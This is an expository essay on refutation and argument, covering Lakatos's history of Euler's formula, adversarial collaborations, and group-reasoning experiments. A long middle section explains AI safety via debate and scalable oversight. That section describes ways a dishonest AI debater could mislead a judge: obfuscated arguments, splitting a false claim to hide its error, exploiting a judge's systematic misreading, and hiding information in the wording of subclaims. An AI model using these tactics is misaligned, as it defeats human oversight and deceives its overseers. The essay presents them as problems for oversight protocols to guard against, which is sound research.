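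Step 2 needs a similar repair. If a small cube sits in the middle of the top face of a large one, the surface has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, so the total is 3, although the surface can be stretched flat. The exposed top of the large cube is a ring, and the first line drawn across it adds an edge without dividing the ring into two faces. This breaks the rule that every new edge adds a face, so the theorem must also require that no face has a hole.

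Both methods save the formula by limiting which solids it covers. But Delta excludes solids because the formula fails for them, so he learns nothing else about them. The repaired theorem gives conditions that anyone can check before counting, and they explain why the formula works when it does. These conditions later led mathematicians to find that a solid with h tunnels through it, and no holes in its faces, has V − E + F = 2 − 2h. The picture frame, with one tunnel, is an ordinary case of that rule.

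*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) agrees that Euler's formula turned out to mark off an important class of polyhedra, those whose surfaces can be deformed into a sphere. It disputes Lakatos's view that proofs and refutations drive such changes. The history in Lakatos's footnotes gives that doubt some support. Simon Lhuilier got the idea for the hollow cube from a mineral collection, where he saw crystals enclosed inside other, translucent crystals, and he published the counterexample about a year after Cauchy's proof. Argument alone might have taken much longer to produce it.

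Publishing the refutation didn't end the dispute either. Johann Hessel had to rediscover the hollow cube twenty years later. By 1890, the refutation had been in print for nearly eighty years and anyone could have checked it with a pencil, but the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières still maintained that Cauchy had put the formula beyond doubt. He dismissed the exceptions as not being true polyhedra.

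### Opponents who run the test together

The losing side can usually blame an assumption or a definition, so it might help if opponents agreed on these before seeing the result. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree do research together, usually with a neutral third party. Knowledge at Wharton credits the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

Kahneman used adversarial collaboration in a dispute about whether money makes people happier. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a survey of Americans, and found that happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth analysed 1.7 million reports that 33,391 working adults had made on their phones, and found that happiness kept rising above that level. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023)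 describes how Kahneman and Killingsworth settled their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

Kahneman first accepted that Killingsworth had the more sensitive measure and was right about the average, while Killingsworth accepted that the levelling-off was real and that a good study ought to reproduce it. They guessed that the levelling-off might occur only in an unhappy minority, and looked for it in Killingsworth's data. For people at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21, and among the happiest people it was steeper above $100,000 than below.

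They also explained how both studies had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton used a survey from 2008 and 2009 that asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt enjoyment the day before, and people with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum on the positive ones. Such questions can identify unhappy people but can't separate the happy from the very happy. Killingsworth had a better scale but looked only at averages, which hid the pattern among the least happy people. This is close to the outcome Mill thought most common, where each side has part of the truth and the answer combines them.

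The combination may be wrong, though. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) points out that the collaborators had taken their threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at $100,000, and the fitted line for the unhappiest 15% did jump there, which they didn't mention. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the relationship, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line. He had only aggregated data, and he concludes that the evidence for a levelling-off is weak, not that happiness doesn't level off. One of the original opponents had proposed the threshold and the other had accepted it, so neither had much reason to attack it, and the objection came from outside the debate.

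A larger collaboration, called Cogitate, tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and its supporters think this network is probably towards the back of the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

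Before the test, supporters of both theories and neutral researchers wrote down the predictions and what would count as passing or failing. The neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity with one of three methods. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the image lasted.

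Both theories did badly on some of their predictions. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the researchers didn't find the predicted sustained synchronisation. They could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, with about 70% accuracy, but mostly couldn't tell which way a face was turned. They also found no general burst of activity when an image vanished.

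Nobody conceded defeat. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. The design made it hard to blame the missing burst on weak instruments, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared. But Ferrante and colleagues had openly acknowledged another possible excuse. The test was about where in the brain each theory's process happens, so a theorist could give up the location and keep the theory. Someone who was always surer of the theory than of the location will do that, like the astronomer who blamed her assumptions.

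The dispute had also grown bitter. After the consortium announced its first results in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the two theories in monkeys and mice, and its authors include supporters of both. The consortium's experiment has so far given each side specific failures to explain, which is more than years of separate research had done, but the two sides still disagree about what those failures mean.

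### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they are convinced. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked for this effect in the life sciences by comparing the specialities of 452 eminent researchers who died while still active with similar specialities whose leading figure lived.

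After star scientists died, their former collaborators published less in the stars' fields, while people who had never worked with them published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had held posts that let them block rivals' grants or papers. Outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice, perhaps because they didn't want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field.

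The study suggests that some researchers had ideas worth publishing but kept them out of a field for years, in a profession that rewards new results. It doesn't show that the dead scientists were wrong, since a highly cited paper can be mistaken and a field may simply turn to new questions. But Popper's scheme depends on someone making the criticism, and unlimited time to object is little help if the people best placed to do so wait until the scientist they would criticize has died.

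## Refutation before a judge who cannot check everything

A scientist's critics can take decades to find a mistake, and they can check each other's work. Someone who supervises an AI system may have neither advantage. Suppose the system writes a million-line program and reports that the program is safe to run. Reading every line might take the supervisor longer than writing the program by hand. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways a weaker judge can supervise a more capable system.

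In the simplest arrangement, called consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in experiments, judges are less accurate with a consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters. There are also theorems about what an opponent can add, and they give unusually exact conditions for debate to work.

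### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to play a debate game. Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which debater said the most useful true things. One wins and the other loses, so anything that helps one debater hurts the other.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped the debate after Alice's objection, she would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. She should wait until one debater gives up because nothing more he could say would change her mind. The debaters never mention the beaches or the weather,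 because ideal debaters follow only the line of argument that decides the question. Similarly, two strong Go players can show who is better in one game, without anyone examining all the other games they might have played.

This kind of debate differs from a trial in two ways. Nobody assigns the sides, so both debaters can give the same answer, and a debater loses if the opponent refutes a single point, however good the others were. That rule lets a short debate settle a long argument, but it suits chains of reasoning better than collections of weak evidence. A debater with ten weak clues needs to state how confident he is in each, so that his opponent can attack only the clues whose strength the debater overstated.

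The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This requires both that Bob find the flaw in Alice's lie and that the judge recognize it as a flaw. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Suppose a county has counted the lorries that crossed a bridge on each of 1,024 days, and the question is how many crossed altogether. The right answer is 51,200, but Alice says 51,300. The judge has time to look up only one day's count.

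Alice has to give separate totals for the first 512 days and the last 512. The correct figures are 25,500 and 25,700. Hers must add up to 51,300, which the judge can check, so at least one of them is wrong. Suppose she says 25,600 and 25,700. Bob disputes the first, and Alice has to split it into two totals for 256 days each. She can put her extra hundred lorries in either half or divide them between the two, but she can't get rid of them. After ten halvings she is claiming a total for a single day, perhaps 150 lorries when the true count was 50. The judge looks up the count for that day and Bob wins.

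The judge has checked ten additions and one count. Doubling the number of days would add only one more round, so a million days would take about 20 rounds. If Alice gives the right total, she can support it with correct figures in every round, and Bob will lose no matter which half he picks. Her best opening move is therefore to give the right total. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the prime numbers below some limit, where the judge finishes by testing whether one number is prime.

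### From sums to PSPACE

Halving also works for computations. Suppose a computer runs for a trillion steps, but the contents of its memory always fit on one page. Alice claims to know the memory's final contents. She then has to state its contents at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After 40 rounds of this, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by reading two pages, the memory before the step and the memory after it.

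PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question, such as its square or cube. The running time can grow exponentially. PSPACE includes working out the best move in any board game that must end within a polynomial number of turns.

Irving and colleagues use a known theorem about PSPACE to show that debate can settle any problem in it. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q after hearing the debaters' statements, with H = 1 if Alice wins. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when:

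∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₁ such that, for every reply x₂ by Bob, she has an answer x₃, and so on, until the judge decides for her. If only Alice speaks, the judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With each extra turn, the judge can settle a class of problems at least as large. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, although the judge needs only polynomial time.

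The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning each debater always finds a winning statement if one exists, however long the search takes. No real system can do that, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy. Halving also fails for processes that involve chance. If Alice simulates a thousand tosses of a fair coin and reports that every one landed heads, Bob can't point to an impossible toss, even though a run of a thousand heads is absurdly unlikely.

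The judge may also have to check steps she doesn't understand. Suppose Alice and her opponent agree that the free functor, a mathematical object, is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. If Alice then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never heard of functors can still see that she has contradicted herself. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical.

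### Questions too long for the debate

The lorry debate is short because each subtotal summarises many counts at once. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies debaters who can reveal only one fact at a time. In a "feature debate", the world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers, then take turns revealing features, N each. They have no reason to lie about a feature, because the judge could check it.

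The judge starts with the right probabilities, updates them correctly on each feature she sees, and arrives at an estimate. The first debater's score is:

|estimate − second debater's answer| − |estimate − first debater's answer|

The second debater's score is the negative of this, so both debaters do best by predicting what the judge will end up believing. Kovařík and Carey prove that this leads them to the truth if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater could reveal all of those features alone.

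The judge can go wrong if more features matter. Suppose the question is what share of 30 fair coins landed heads, and each debater can show ten coins. Twenty landed heads. The debater who wants a high estimate shows ten heads, and the other shows ten tails. The judge expects half of the remaining ten to be heads, so she settles on 50%. All ten are heads, so the right answer is 67%. But because the judge will settle on 50%, both debaters do best by giving that answer from the start.

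For some questions, even a nearly complete set of facts is useless. A judge who has seen 29 of the 30 coins still has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the number of heads is even, just as Ann and Ben did before they compared coins. Irving and colleagues would reward a debater for admitting ignorance in such a case if he could defend the claim that the debate was too short to settle the question.

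The judge can also go wrong if each new fact reverses the effect of the last. In the holiday debate, a limit of three statements favours Alaska and a limit of four favours Bali. In a feature debate, speaking second is never a disadvantage, so Kovařík and Carey choose the first speaker at random. They also find that their simple model reproduces debaters' temptation to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing.

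### An error that neither debater can find

Bob wins the lorry debate because he can add up 512 numbers and see which half is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which the honest side couldn't do anything similar. In these debates, people argued for right and wrong answers to physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics.

Barnes and Christiano blocked several dishonest tactics. In one, a debater made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy, cross-examination, is to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. With human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

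Another problem was overconfidence. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, a debater who calls it 99.99% likely will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities by a rule that penalises rare, large errors so heavily that honest probabilities score best on average.

They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and each step takes a week to check. Bob has good independent reasons to know that the conclusion is false, but he doesn't know where the error is. He can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the judge spends a week checking a step he picks, she will almost certainly find that it is correct.

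Suppose instead that all 1,000 steps are right and Bob is the dishonest one. He can say the same thing. If the judge considers the two cases equally likely, then checks one step and finds it correct, her confidence in the argument should rise from 50% to 50.025%. To have an even chance of finding the error if there is one, she would have to check 500 steps, which would take nearly ten years.

She could do much better with an argument that fails only when at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong. If such an argument is bad, checking 20 steps at random gives her about an 88% chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can make an argument trustworthy only if the argument is small enough to search or can survive a fair number of mistakes.

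Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be infeasible. Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could use that to find the factors. They doubted that this example would fool a judge, since Bob might be able to explain that testing for primality is much easier than finding factors. They were more worried about the physics questions, where they could find no clear difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

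They also give a recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks some claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false, and nobody knows which. She then splits each of them in the same way. After ten rounds she has made 1,024 claims, one of which is false. Ten halvings were enough to catch her in the lorry debate, but here Bob has to guess at every one, so his chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024.

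An expert may recognise such an argument as bad from long experience with similar problems, but that experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check, so refutability fails.

### Writing out the whole argument

Alice can hide an error because she doesn't have to justify a claim until Bob disputes it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the right answer has the higher expected score even if its computing time is limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requires the debaters to write out the full argument for their claims in steps that a human could judge. Bob can then go through all of it and find the error.

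For a large program, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism before Bob makes it. Halving would then lose its main advantage, which is that the debaters spell out only the small part of the argument they disagree about.

### Paying the prover for the estimator's mistakes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to keep short debates without requiring Bob to find the error. In their protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. It works as follows:

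1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob says how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. She breaks that subclaim down in the same way, and they continue until they reach a claim that the judge can settle directly.

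Each time Alice breaks a claim down, Bob's estimates for the parts imply a new probability for the whole. Alice's average reward for that round is proportional to:

direction × (new probability − old probability)

The direction is +1 if she said Bob's estimate was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. For example, if Bob gave a claim 60% and his estimates for its parts imply 80%, Alice gains in proportion to 0.2 if she said "too low" and loses as much if she said "too high". In the last round, the judge's verdict of 1 or 0 replaces the new probability. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. The rewards grow from round to round, so the judge's verdict counts most. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which increases with how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

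Bob can now deal with the false argument of 1,000 steps. He says that exactly one step is wrong but that he has no idea which. Each step is then 99.9% likely to be right, although the whole argument has no chance of being right. If Alice picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. The proof requires each round to have few subclaims, because 1,000 subclaims have 2^1000 true/false combinations. Ten rounds with two subclaims each would still cover 1,024 steps.

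Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. Both use a number ρ (rho) that measures how sensitive an argument is to small doubts about its parts. Let d be the number of times Alice breaks a claim down.

- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable enough, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** whatever strategy Alice uses, there is an estimator, needing not much more computing than she does, who holds her average reward to at most P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

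Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 4 and a single breakdown, an honest Alice earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. If she is right only 60% of the time, a good enough Bob can limit her to 0.0375 plus η. She therefore does best by answering correctly, and her trainers can tell from her average reward whether she has learned to do so.

### Why the protocol rejects some true claims

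An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of the published studies found effective. In a small version of the example, four of six studies favour the drug.

Suppose all four studies are sound, but Bob wants the judge to reject the claim that most of the six studies support the drug. He says that one of the four is wrong and he doesn't know which. Only three of the six would then support the drug, so the claim's probability falls to 0%, while the probability that each of the four is sound falls only to 75%. A change of 25 percentage points in the subclaims has changed the conclusion by 100, so ρ is 4. But Alice can pick any of the four, say that 75% is too low, and earn 0.25 when the judge agrees, whereas Bob would have lost only 0.0625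 by being honest.

A valid proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, is much more fragile. Bob again says that one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. The conclusion falls from 100% to 0% while each step falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, so ρ is 1,000. Even if Alice knows that every step is right, she can earn only 0.001 by exposing him, and he has saved himself most of the 0.0625. Setting ρ to 1,000 in the rules would restore the guarantee, but the guaranteed reward would be one millionth, far too small to be much use in training.

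Bob's estimates here are the same as those he honestly gave for the false argument, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart, and the protocol rejects both arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think rejecting a true argument is a safer mistake than accepting a false one, and Alice can avoid the rejection if she can find even one stable argument for her answer. They suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, leaving debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

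The 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given the others. Three researchers who are now co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it by using the separate probability of each subclaim.

### How much the judge has to read

If Bob does know where the error is, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the bits, or binary digits, that the judge reads. In the lorry debate, Alice could write out all 1,023 additions at the start. Bob would then name the one he disputes, which takes ten bits, and the judge would check only that one.

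If a calculation has m elementary logical steps, each with two inputs, the judge has to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits. Bob's pointer to a step takes log₂ m bits, and that step's inputs and result take the other three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem an efficient debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

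No judge can manage with many fewer bits if every part of the question might matter. Each bit she reads has two possible values, so it can at most double the number of places she might look next. To be able to reach any of a million places, she has to read about 20 bits.

These proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They show that the judge's limited time need not be the obstacle, but Bob still has to know which step to challenge, and he doesn't know this when the argument is obfuscated.

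### Whether training finds the best strategies

The theorems describe how good the best strategies are, but don't guarantee that training will find them. Irving and colleagues worry that both debaters might learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to expose them. One debater could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training each debater against a pool of its earlier opponents may help, but the researchers know of no guarantee that it will.

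In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to respond well to whatever Alice currently does, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for each one to Alice. Their soundness proof builds a suitable Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates until Alice can't distinguish them from the truth. Nobody can run that procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. So an efficient Bob exists, but it is unknown whether ordinary training would produce him.

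In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched how debate might form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their sketch combines theory with experimental evidence, since no theorem could show that a particular system had been trained well enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer their protocol as a contribution to the theory and say that the sketch has many other gaps, including that debaters might hide information in the wording of their subclaims and that human judges make systematic errors.

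### Judges with the same blind spot

Even a very rare error by the judge can defeat debate if a debater knows about it. Suppose the judge in the lorry debate always misreads the count for one day, reading 50 as 150. She reads the other 1,023 days correctly, so she is right on 99.9% of days. Alice claims a total of 51,300 and puts her extra hundred lorries on the day the judge misreads. Bob correctly traces Alice's false total to that day through all ten halvings, but the judge misreads the count when she looks it up, so Alice wins and can win this way every time.

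*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) distinguishes average robustness from worst-case robustness. The researchers assigned debaters fixed statements to argue for, so the results concern average robustness. A debater who can choose what to claim can look for the judge's weak points. The paper cites work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) on the worst case and on changes to the judge that make those weak points harder to exploit. It leaves fuller tests of juries to future work.

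In theory, a jury helps because different people may make different mistakes. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time. With eleven judges, this rises to 75%. In the lorry debate, three judges who each misread a different day would always outvote Alice's lie, because at most one of them would misread the day she chose. But if every judge misread the same smudged entry in the county's records, adding more judges wouldn't help.

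## Whether listeners recognise the better argument

A jury can make up for one judge's blind spot only if most of its members recognise the better argument. Psychologists usually test whether people can do this by giving them problems with known answers, letting them argue, and recording who convinces whom.

### When one right person is enough

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis asked when a group will accept the right answer if only one member has found it. They called an answer demonstrable if four conditions hold:

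1. The members agree on a system, such as arithmetic, that determines which answers are right.
2. They have enough information to find the answer within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise the solution when someone shows it to them.
4. The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution.

The puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY meets all four conditions for anyone who can add. The bridge hearing does not meet the third condition, because the councillor doesn't know enough about steel to recognise a sound explanation of the curved lines.

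When an answer is demonstrable, one right member should be able to convince everybody else, a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins". When it is less demonstrable, such as the meaning of a rare word, the right member may need an ally. On a matter of taste, the majority usually gets its way. These patterns lead to very different results. Suppose 20% of people can solve a problem alone, and they form random groups of five:

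| Support that the right answer needs | Chance that the group adopts it |
|---|---|
| One member | 67% |
| Two members | 26% |
| Three members | 6% |

### Four cards

The best-known test of this kind uses a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards lie on a table, showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must work out which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

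Most people choose the E alone or the E and the 4, but the right answer is the E and the 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows even numbers to go with consonants. Like Popper's scientist, the solver has to look for the cards that could refute the rule.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this puzzle to students in 1998. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that 70% to 80% solved it when they could discuss it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of similar people working alone. At those individual rates, 41% to 67% of five-person groups would include someone who could solve it alone. If that person always convinced the rest, this would explain much of the groups' success, though some groups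 probably also worked out the answer together.

In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on Wason's puzzle. Even specialists underestimated how much group discussion helps.

The members of these groups all wanted the right answer, unlike debaters who want to win. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion with auctions in which participants had conflicting incentives, and found that people learned as much about the puzzle as they did in ordinary groups. But the auctions also showed people how much they had earned, which helped them learn. A debate provides no such feedback when the evidence is gone, for example when a crew has already sold the disputed girder for scrap.

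### Argument or confidence

A group might follow the member who is right just because she sounds the most confident. To separate the effect of confidence from that of the argument, Trouche and colleagues first tested arguments without the speaker present. They gave 42 students problems such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Each student then read a short argument that an earlier participant had given, with nothing to show how confident that person was.

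Students who had the wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while students who had the right answer switched in none of 35 cases after reading an argument for the wrong one.

The next experiment used a harder question. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say there's no way to know, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

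Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading the argument for the correct one, and 62 of them could explain why. The more confident half were about as likely to change their minds as the less confident half (42% and 36%). None of the 19 people who were right at first changed their minds after reading the opposing argument.

Trouche and colleagues then asked a new group whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. This time the answer can't be determined, and the argument for "yes" convinced only one of the 26 people who had started with the right answer. So people were responding to the argument's logic and not just its wording.

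In a third experiment, students discussed the original question face to face. Beforehand, 19 of the 87 had solved it alone. After discussion, 14 of the 22 groups agreed on the right answer. These included all 11 groups in which somebody had already found it, even though the most confident member in four of them had started out wrong. In five groups, one person convinced the other members, who all agreed on the same wrong answer. The other three successful groups solved the problem although nobody in them had solved it alone.

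Trouche and colleagues left out one group that had rejected a member's right answer. Its members argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, since widowers don't clearly fit either category. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, they disagreed about the system, so a valid argument within it couldn't settle the question.

The students then tried two new problems alone, one of them altered so that the answer really was unknowable. Thirty-four solved both, so at least 21 of the 55 students in the successful groups failed to apply the solution they had just accepted. They may have followed the argument without mastering it, or just gone along with it.

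Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that people could spread the right answer to a reasoning problem through large groups by arguing for it, but that it spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which argument should matter most, but in other experiments the more confident person has prevailed. They describe one by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek (1997), in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 did when it was wrong. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson (2013) found that someone who alone has the right answer may not mention it if they aren't confident, so the others may never hear the argument for it.

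Groups may also overlook a bad argument for a conclusion they find believable, since nobody has much reason to check the reasoning if everyone already believes the conclusion. For example, someone might argue that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, gave 239 Argentinian students arguments of this kind to judge. Groups did better than individuals overall, but they weren't significantly better at judging the invalid arguments.

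### Strict with others, lenient with ourselves

In 2011 Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber proposed an explanation for why people who reason badly alone do well together. They argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so people are good at both making arguments and judging them. When speaking, people look for reasons that support what they already think and settle for the first ones that seem good enough. When listening, they check other people's reasons more carefully, since otherwise anyone could mislead them. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber described how people produce reasons as "biased and lazy" and how they evaluate them as "much more objective and demanding".

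If this is right, speakers' bias can be useful. Each side gathers the arguments for its own view, so the other side doesn't have to, and strict listeners reject the weak ones. Mercier concludes in a later review that more debate and conflict of opinion lead to better outcomes, because people then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments. This resembles the argument for hiring two advocates instead of one investigator, except that here people look at only one side without being paid to.

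In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested the theory by asking participants to solve reasoning problems and write down their reasons. The researchers later showed each participant one of their own arguments as if it came from somebody else. More than half of those who didn't recognise the argument as their own rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when it was bad.

But listeners aren't always so fair. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found more faults in the study it disliked, and both came away more convinced of their original view. Mercier and Sperber reply that people who read an attack on a view they care about start producing arguments against the attack, so the bias comes from producing arguments rather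 than from judging them.

That may be true, but it limits the theory's use. If having a stake in the outcome makes listeners reason like speakers, then only people who don't mind which side wins will listen strictly and fairly. Hardly anyone has a stake in the puzzle about whether Paul is looking at an unmarried woman. Mill's disinterested bystander could benefit from a debate about the death penalty, but supporters and opponents might only learn to defend their own views better.

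The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected to the evolutionary part of the theory, arguing that reasoning is for thinking and not just for arguing. People also reason alone, for example to plan a journey or imagine what might go wrong. The results on group discussion can't settle that dispute, because a group can do better simply by being more likely to include someone who can solve the problem. The value of debate today depends on people wanting the right answer and having something to argue about, not on why reasoning evolved. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help when members have the same incentives but disagree.

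### When each person has part of the answer

Every member of the group sees all four cards in Wason's puzzle, but in many real decisions the members know different things, and nobody can demonstrate the answer until they combine what they know. Ann, Ben and Cat were in that position because each knew a different fact about fatigue, while all three knew the same fact about the lorry. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone shares favour one option but all the facts together favour another.

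Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first such experiment in 1985. Groups of four students had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. The researchers had written the descriptions so that one candidate was better. When every student read the full descriptions, 67% preferred that candidate before discussion, and 83% of the groups chose him.

In another condition, the researchers divided the best candidate's good points among the four students, so that each saw only some of them, and did the same with a rival's bad points. Only 25% of students preferred the best candidate before discussion. The groups could have reconstructed his full record by talking, but only 24% of the groups chose him.

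Chance alone makes people talk about what they all know. If each person has a probability p of mentioning any fact they know, and n people know it, then the group hears it with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group will hear a fact that all four know 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows 30% of the time. Shared facts also seem more trustworthy, because other members can confirm them.

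Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies, covering 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. They talked far more about what they all knew than about what only one of them knew, and the groups that discussed more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

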